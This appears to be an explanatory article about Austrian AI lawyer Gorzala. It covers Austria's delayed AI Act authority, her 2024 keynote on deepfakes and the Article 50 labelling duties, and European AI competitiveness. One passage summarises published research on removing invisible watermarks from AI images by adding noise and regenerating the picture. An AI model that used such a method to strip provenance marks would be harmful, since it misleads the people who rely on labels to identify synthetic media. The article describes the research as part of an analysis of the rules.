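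She used the same two countries as examples of different ways to organise an authority. Spain was setting up a new one for AI, while the Netherlands was giving the work to existing authorities. A new body can concentrate scarce specialists in one place. Existing authorities already know their sectors, such as banking or medical devices, but may interpret the same rule differently. Gorzala did not recommend either model for Austria. She thought it would be decisive for the desk to start work and give companies clear guidance quickly.

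She was right that companies could not wait for an authority, because a firm choosing software in 2024 needed to know how the AI Act might classify it. The desk could at least explain the rules, but its guidance is not binding, and a future authority may interpret the Act differently. Its advice is therefore only a partial substitute for deciding quickly who will enforce the law.

### More than a year without an authority

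The AI Act required each country to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A notifying authority approves and supervises the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

Austria missed the deadline. Pröll admitted the delay and promised a solution "by the end of the summer", according to VOL.AT's *AI Authority Arrives Late*. Under its programme, the coalition would build on the service desk to create the authority, much as Tursky had planned. But the parties were still negotiating whether to house it at RTR, and Pröll thought there might be "smarter options".

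A year later, the Greens complained in a press release of 30 July 2026, APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), that there was still no government bill. Their digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, blamed disputes over which office should be responsible. He criticised the government again in October in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026), after Stocker proposed a United Nations AI centre for Vienna. Zorba liked the idea but wanted the government to do its domestic work first.

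Zorba, an opposition politician, has a stake in the matter because he co-sponsored the bill that created the desk and the board. But Pröll has confirmed the main point. According to News.at's *Pröll* (2026), he said on 21 November 2026 that an AI complaints office would already exist if it were up to him, and that the parties had disagreed about its basic structure. Agreement may have been harder because the SPÖ and NEOS, now the ÖVP's partners, both voted against the service desk in committee in 2024.

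For now, the gap mainly affects the AI Act's bans and its disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An Austrian who sees an unlabelled deepfake in an advertisement can ask the service desk what the law requires, but no national AI authority can make the advertiser comply.

Pröll hopes to settle the matter by the end of 2026. People could then complain about missing AI labels, for example. He wants to fit the office into the existing administration and avoid overlapping responsibilities, which sounds closer to the Dutch model that Gorzala described. NEOS wants a single authority for AI and other digital matters. A complaints office alone would not be enough for the AI Act, because someone must also supervise the testing organisations and inspect products. Even if the coalition agrees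 in December, the new authority will need a legal basis and specialist staff before it can do that work.

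## The 2024 parliamentary keynote and other public speaking

Gorzala praised the service desk in April 2024 at a two-hour forum on AI in the Austrian economy. She gave the last of its four keynotes, on media and democracy, and then joined a panel. The other speakers were Tristan Post, who teaches AI and entrepreneurship at the Technical University of Munich, Ludmila Georgieva, who heads government affairs at Google Austria, and Isabell Claus, who runs the Viennese AI company thinkers.ai. The official transcript, the Austrian Parliament's *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (2024), is the fullest public record of Gorzala's views.

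Gorzala told the audience that she had worked on artificial intelligence, at the intersection of business law and regulation, for 15 years. None of her speaker profiles lists that much AI experience, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the four years in digital regulation that she reported to WomenTech Network. She may have merged two statements while speaking.

### Opportunities for the media

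Gorzala began by describing what generative AI could do for the media. A press release or campaign image that used to take hours or days now took minutes. Disney was using AI to refine actors' expressions and change their apparent age, and the Paris sound research institute Ircam could recreate voices from Édith Piaf to Falco. Streaming services could show each viewer a different picture for the same film. She thought generative AI could "democratise" creativity by letting anyone produce media.

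Some of her examples were too generous to the technology. She said OpenAI's video generator Sora could produce sequences of several minutes, but OpenAI had announced clips of up to one minute that February and had not yet released the tool to the public. She also mentioned software that reads a script of more than 100 pages in six minutes and predicts its success in the cinema with over 80% accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how many films succeed. If four out of five films lose money, a program that always predicts a loss is right 80% of the time.

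### Where the deepfake figures come from

Gorzala then turned to disinformation and fraud. By her figures, there were about 100,000 deepfake videos online in 2023, 550% more than in 2019, and fraud attempts supported by generative AI had risen by 3,000%. She said anyone could turn a still image into a short video for free in under 25 minutes.

She named no source in the speech, but the number of videos, the 550% and the 25 minutes all match a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, an American website about security products, which counted 95,820 videos. The 550% rise was probably measured from the 14,678 videos that the Dutch company Deeptrace found in 2019, since a 550% increase on that number gives about 95,400.

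The same report classed 98% of the videos as pornographic, and its 25-minute figure was an estimate of the time needed to make a pornographic clip of someone from one photograph. Gorzala mentioned neither fact. She was speaking about democracy, but the figures she cited mostly describe the sexual abuse of women. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images without consent addresses that abuse more directly than the labels she went on to discuss.

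The 3,000% matches a figure from Onfido, a British company that checks people's identity online, for example when they open a bank account. Onfido counted 31 times as many attempts to fool its checks with deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022, a rise of 3,000%, probably from a small base. This is reasonable evidence that fraudsters had started using deepfakes, but it comes from one company's customers, and that company sells protection against deepfakes. Gorzala's wording suggested that the figure measured AI-supported fraud in general, which it does not.

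### The Slovak recording

Her main political example came from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Gorzala described it as a dubious message about the Ukraine crisis, which was a major campaign issue but not the subject of the recording. She said it had spread hundreds of thousands of times during the 48-hour silence before the vote, when parties could hardly correct it, and had a "massive impact" on the election.

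The point about timing is good. A forger who publishes just before the silence begins gets the full benefit of the lie, while the victim and the press have to be careful about answering. But the evidence for a massive impact is poor. Robert Fico's party Smer won by nearly five percentage points, or about 148,000 votes, and had led most polls for months. The recording could have changed the winner only if about 74,000 people switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer in two days, or if twice as many stayed at home.

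Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2024, four months after the speech. They found no good evidence that the recording had decided the election, and pointed to older causes such as low trust in institutions and politicians who spread disinformation themselves. A smaller effect is possible but would be very hard to measure now. Gorzala was repeating what many newspapers had written, though she stated it as fact.

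### The labelling duties

Gorzala presented the AI Act's transparency rules as a remedy. According to Romero-Moreno, the Act addresses deepfakes through the definition in Article 3(60), the duties in Article 50, and recitals 132 to 137. Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers.

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone talks to a chatbot or avatar | Provider | Make clear that it is a machine | Obvious from the context |
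| A tool generates text, images, sound or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing help, or no substantial change to the original |
| Someone publishes a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | In art and satire, the disclosure may be discreet |
| Someone publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

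Gorzala illustrated the exception for art with the Minions, the yellow cartoon figures, because it would be absurd to label every one of them "artificially generated". The example doesn't really fit, because a deepfake must resemble an existing person, object, place or event and falsely appear authentic, and nobody mistakes a Minion for something real. A better example is a feature film with a deepfake of a dead politician giving a speech he never gave. The producers have to disclose the deepfake, but they can do so in the credits.

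She complained that every rule came with an exception, which confused both consumers and the media industry. For example, a newspaper article drafted by a chatbot needs no label if an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it. But if the editor illustrates it with a photorealistic AI image of the chancellor at an event that never took place, the image needs a label, however carefully the editor has checked it. Each exception makes sense by itself, but the editor has to know that review removes only the first duty. *Hinweise zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (Remmertz, 2026), the German Federal Bar's eleven-page guide to AI in law firms, has about two pages on Article 50, so the Bar evidently expects lawyers to need help too.

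### Whether the marks survive

Gorzala also asked whether the technology that creates a watermark could be used to remove it. That depends on the kind of mark. The simplest is metadata, a note attached to the file, which a screenshot does not copy. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it consists of tiny changes across the whole image, which software can still recognise after some cropping or compression.

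But generative AI can remove many of these watermarks too, much as Gorzala suspected. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues had shown this in 2023, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*. They added random noise to an image until it obscured the watermark, then used a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture that looked almost the same to a person. Watermarks that alter the picture's composition survive this better, but the changes are visible. Article 50 allows for such limits by requiring marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

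So a mark is good evidence that AI made an image, but a missing mark proves very little. On the panel, Post raised the broader objection that the AI Act was unlikely to stop people willing to clone a child's voice to extort money, any more than a speed limit stops every driver. The same objection applies to the Slovak recording, since an anonymous forger would hardly have labelled it. The duties mainly help with companies, media and parties that want to obey the law, and they make it easier for platforms to sort the rest. According to the International Bar Association's report *Deepfakes*, lawyers on a panel in November 2025 similarly considered the Act a meaningful foundation but "only a beginning", which would need national rules and more detailed legislation to be effective.

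### The duties in late 2026

Everything in the table now applies, even to older generators. Sebastian Schrittwieser of the University of Vienna explained on Austrian television what this means in practice. A chatbot has to identify itself at the first contact, so a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. An estate agent who uses AI to add furniture to a photo of an empty living room has to label the picture in the listing.

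Private use is exempt, but Schrittwieser reads the exemption narrowly. Someone can send an unlabelled joke picture of a relative to the family's WhatsApp group. The exemption ends when the content is aimed at a wider public or has a political purpose, so it would not apply to much of the election material that worried Gorzala. Even a private picture can violate data protection law or a person's right to their own image.

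This is clearer than what the media had in 2024, so it partly meets her call for clarity. But Austria still has no authority that can take action when a label is missing.

### Does regulation deter founders?

The sharpest disagreement of the morning began with the ethics guidelines that preceded the AI Act. Gorzala argued that a binding law was needed because the EU's principles for trustworthy AI, in place since 2018, were voluntary, not everyone followed them, and AI systems still caused people serious harm. Her date is slightly off, since the EU's expert group published a draft in December 2018 and the final guidelines in April 2019.

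Claus, who saw the law differently, had said in her keynote that Europe has a strong "regulation muscle" and a minimal "technology muscle", and that it has failed for 30 years to build internationally successful technology companies. On the panel she argued that European debates turn to caution too quickly. She said founders hesitate because they cannot tell how risky their product is under the rules, or will be later, and that this delay puts them at a serious disadvantage in a market where size matters most.

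Gorzala replied that the AI Act could not be the obstacle to innovation because it did not exist yet. She blamed a culture that punishes failure, the emigration of good researchers, and too little investment in infrastructure and startups. She had made the same argument to Schrack Seconet four months earlier, saying that Europe had no major generative AI company even though there had been no AI Act.

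This is a convincing explanation of how Europe fell behind. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, almost a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Claus's own figure of 30 years puts the start of the problem at about 1994, long before the EU's data protection regulation and AI law. A lack of AI legislation has not been enough for success elsewhere in Europe either. Britain left the EU before the proposal, and its best-known AI company, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014.

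It is a much weaker answer to Claus. A startup that raises money in 2022 for a product it will sell in 2026 has to consider the law of 2026, and by April 2024 Parliament had already approved the text. In the AI startup survey that the European AI Forum had supported in 2022, half of the startups expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU. These are only stated intentions, but they show that a proposal can worry founders. Gorzala's own practice also depended on companies acting before the law applied, since they were already paying her to prepare them for it.

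Post supplied the best evidence for Claus. He described companies that sell medical products in the United States but no longer in Europe, because the EU's rules for medical devices have made it too expensive. He also found that startups struggled to prepare for the AI Act because so much of it was still undefined. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a later white paper based on interviews, similarly reported that small and medium-sized firms often found it hard to work out which rules applied to a particular use, especially where the AI Act overlapped with the law on medical devices, machinery or finance.

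Investment is the hardest cause to separate from regulation. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put private AI investment in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States and under $2 billion each in Germany and France, which supports Gorzala's diagnosis. But investors also consider expected rules, so regulation could have caused some of the gap. The gap is probably too large and too old for the AI Act to explain more than a small part of it.

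The EU has since moved some way towards Claus's position by postponing the high-risk requirements. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amending law weakens the Act, encourages industry lobbying and damages the EU's credibility. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), from a civil society organisation that contributed to EDRi's analysis, expresses relief that lawmakers rejected some of the most dangerous changes. The postponement could eventually roughly test the dispute. If fear of the rules was holding founders back, more of them should start companies in the affected fields before December 2027, although funding and the available models will also have changed.

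### Computing power

Gorzala later added computing power to her list, when an audience member blamed Austria's slow progress on missing fibre-optic cables. She thought chips and electricity were bigger problems than cables. Training large models takes clusters of graphics processors, and Europe had few of them, spread across too many places.

Scattering matters because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Ten thousand processors split into ten groups in different countries spend much more time waiting for data than the same number in one building. The EU's AI Factories have added capacity but haven't really solved this problem. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19, including Austria's, which spreads the money widely. They are useful to a small firm adapting an existing model, but less so to anyone trying to train a leading one. For that, the Commission announced a €20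 billion fund in February 2025 for a few "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. This is much closer to what Gorzala was asking for.

### Smaller European models

Gorzala told Schrack Seconet that it made no sense for Europe to use the chips to "play copycat" and attempt a European ChatGPT. She saw better chances in models that combine text and images, in open source, and in smaller models for particular industries, since finance has different requirements from medicine or security.

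In Parliament she added a cultural argument. The newspaper Der Standard had asked an image generator for Māori warriors and got men who, she joked, could have come from the Zillertal, a valley in Tyrol. She suggested that Europe might need its own tools with European values, because the large ones came from the United States or China. On the panel, however, she counted the French company Mistral among the four big providers. The Māori example is also an odd argument for European models, since European developers have no more pictures of Māori than American ones do.

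Post accepted the case for languages with little written material but not for German, which has plenty. He expected that a "Bavaria-GPT" then under development would never reach the market. He thought Europe's advantage lay in data that others could not get, such as German-language medical records. This is a stronger version of Gorzala's argument for specialised models, because it gives a reason why an American company could not simply build the same thing.

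The results since then have been mixed. The opportunity in text and images was already closing when she described it. Google presented Gemini, which handles both, in the week of the AI Act deal. She was right about the copycats. In September 2024 the German company Aleph Alpha, which had co-signed the Forum's statement on foundation models, turned away from building large language models because having a European model was not enough of a business. Mistral, the main counterexample, kept building general models and raised €1.7 billion a year later.

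Specialised models have done less well than she expected, even in finance. Bloomberg trained a model with 50 billion parameters largely on financial texts in 2023, and within months Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that the general-purpose GPT-4 was clearly better at answering questions about financial reports. But small models are cheap to run, and a hospital can keep one on its own computers so that patient data never leave the building. The European Commission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025), its plan for getting industry and government to use AI, includes both specialised small models and advanced general-purpose ones.

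### Other talks

Most of Gorzala's other documented appearances date from 2024, and for several of them only a title or a profile survives:

- On 8 February 2024 she spoke in Cannes on "Is an open-source community around AI possible?", according to WAICF. Her answer was probably yes, given what she had told Schrack Seconet.
- On 14 March 2024 she explained solved and unsolved questions of the AI Act to the creative industry in Paris. Ircam's *Decoding the AI Act* (2024) is a recording of more than 80 minutes. Her example of Ircam's synthetic voices, a month later in Vienna, may come from this visit.
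- For the Women in Tech Global Conference she chose the relationship between AI innovation and regulation. WomenTech Network quotes her hope that Europe would become an "innovation superpower" as well as a regulatory one. The conference listing is headed 2024 but has a calendar entry for 23 May 2025, so she may have spoken in either year.
- The European Forum Alpbach, an annual gathering of people from politics, business and science in Tyrol, listed her as a speaker for August 2024, and UNLEASH did so for its conference on human resources that October. Neither profile gives a topic.

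She also spoke at an event of the Austrian Economic Chamber, which represents the country's businesses. Her slides are undated but list the AI Act as "2023/24?", so the talk was probably in 2023. In them, she argues that trustworthy AI is good business, regulation is increasing everywhere, AI skills are crucial, and AI should augment people, not replace them.

Claus's experience contradicts the first of these. She had expected the EU's data protection regulation to help sell her former company's security software, but told the panel that it never brought in any revenue. One company's sales are weak evidence, but Gorzala's slides contain no evidence for the opposite view. Claus also disagreed about replacement, arguing that AI was already taking over part of the work in software development and that IT departments had been too slow to notice.

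Gorzala's recorded arguments on all these subjects come from 2023 and 2024, before the EU changed the timetable. SwissCognitive's later profile still lists AI governance, compliance and startup strategy as her fields, which suggests that the focus of her work has stayed the same. It does not show whether she welcomed the postponement or still thinks regulation is not the obstacle.
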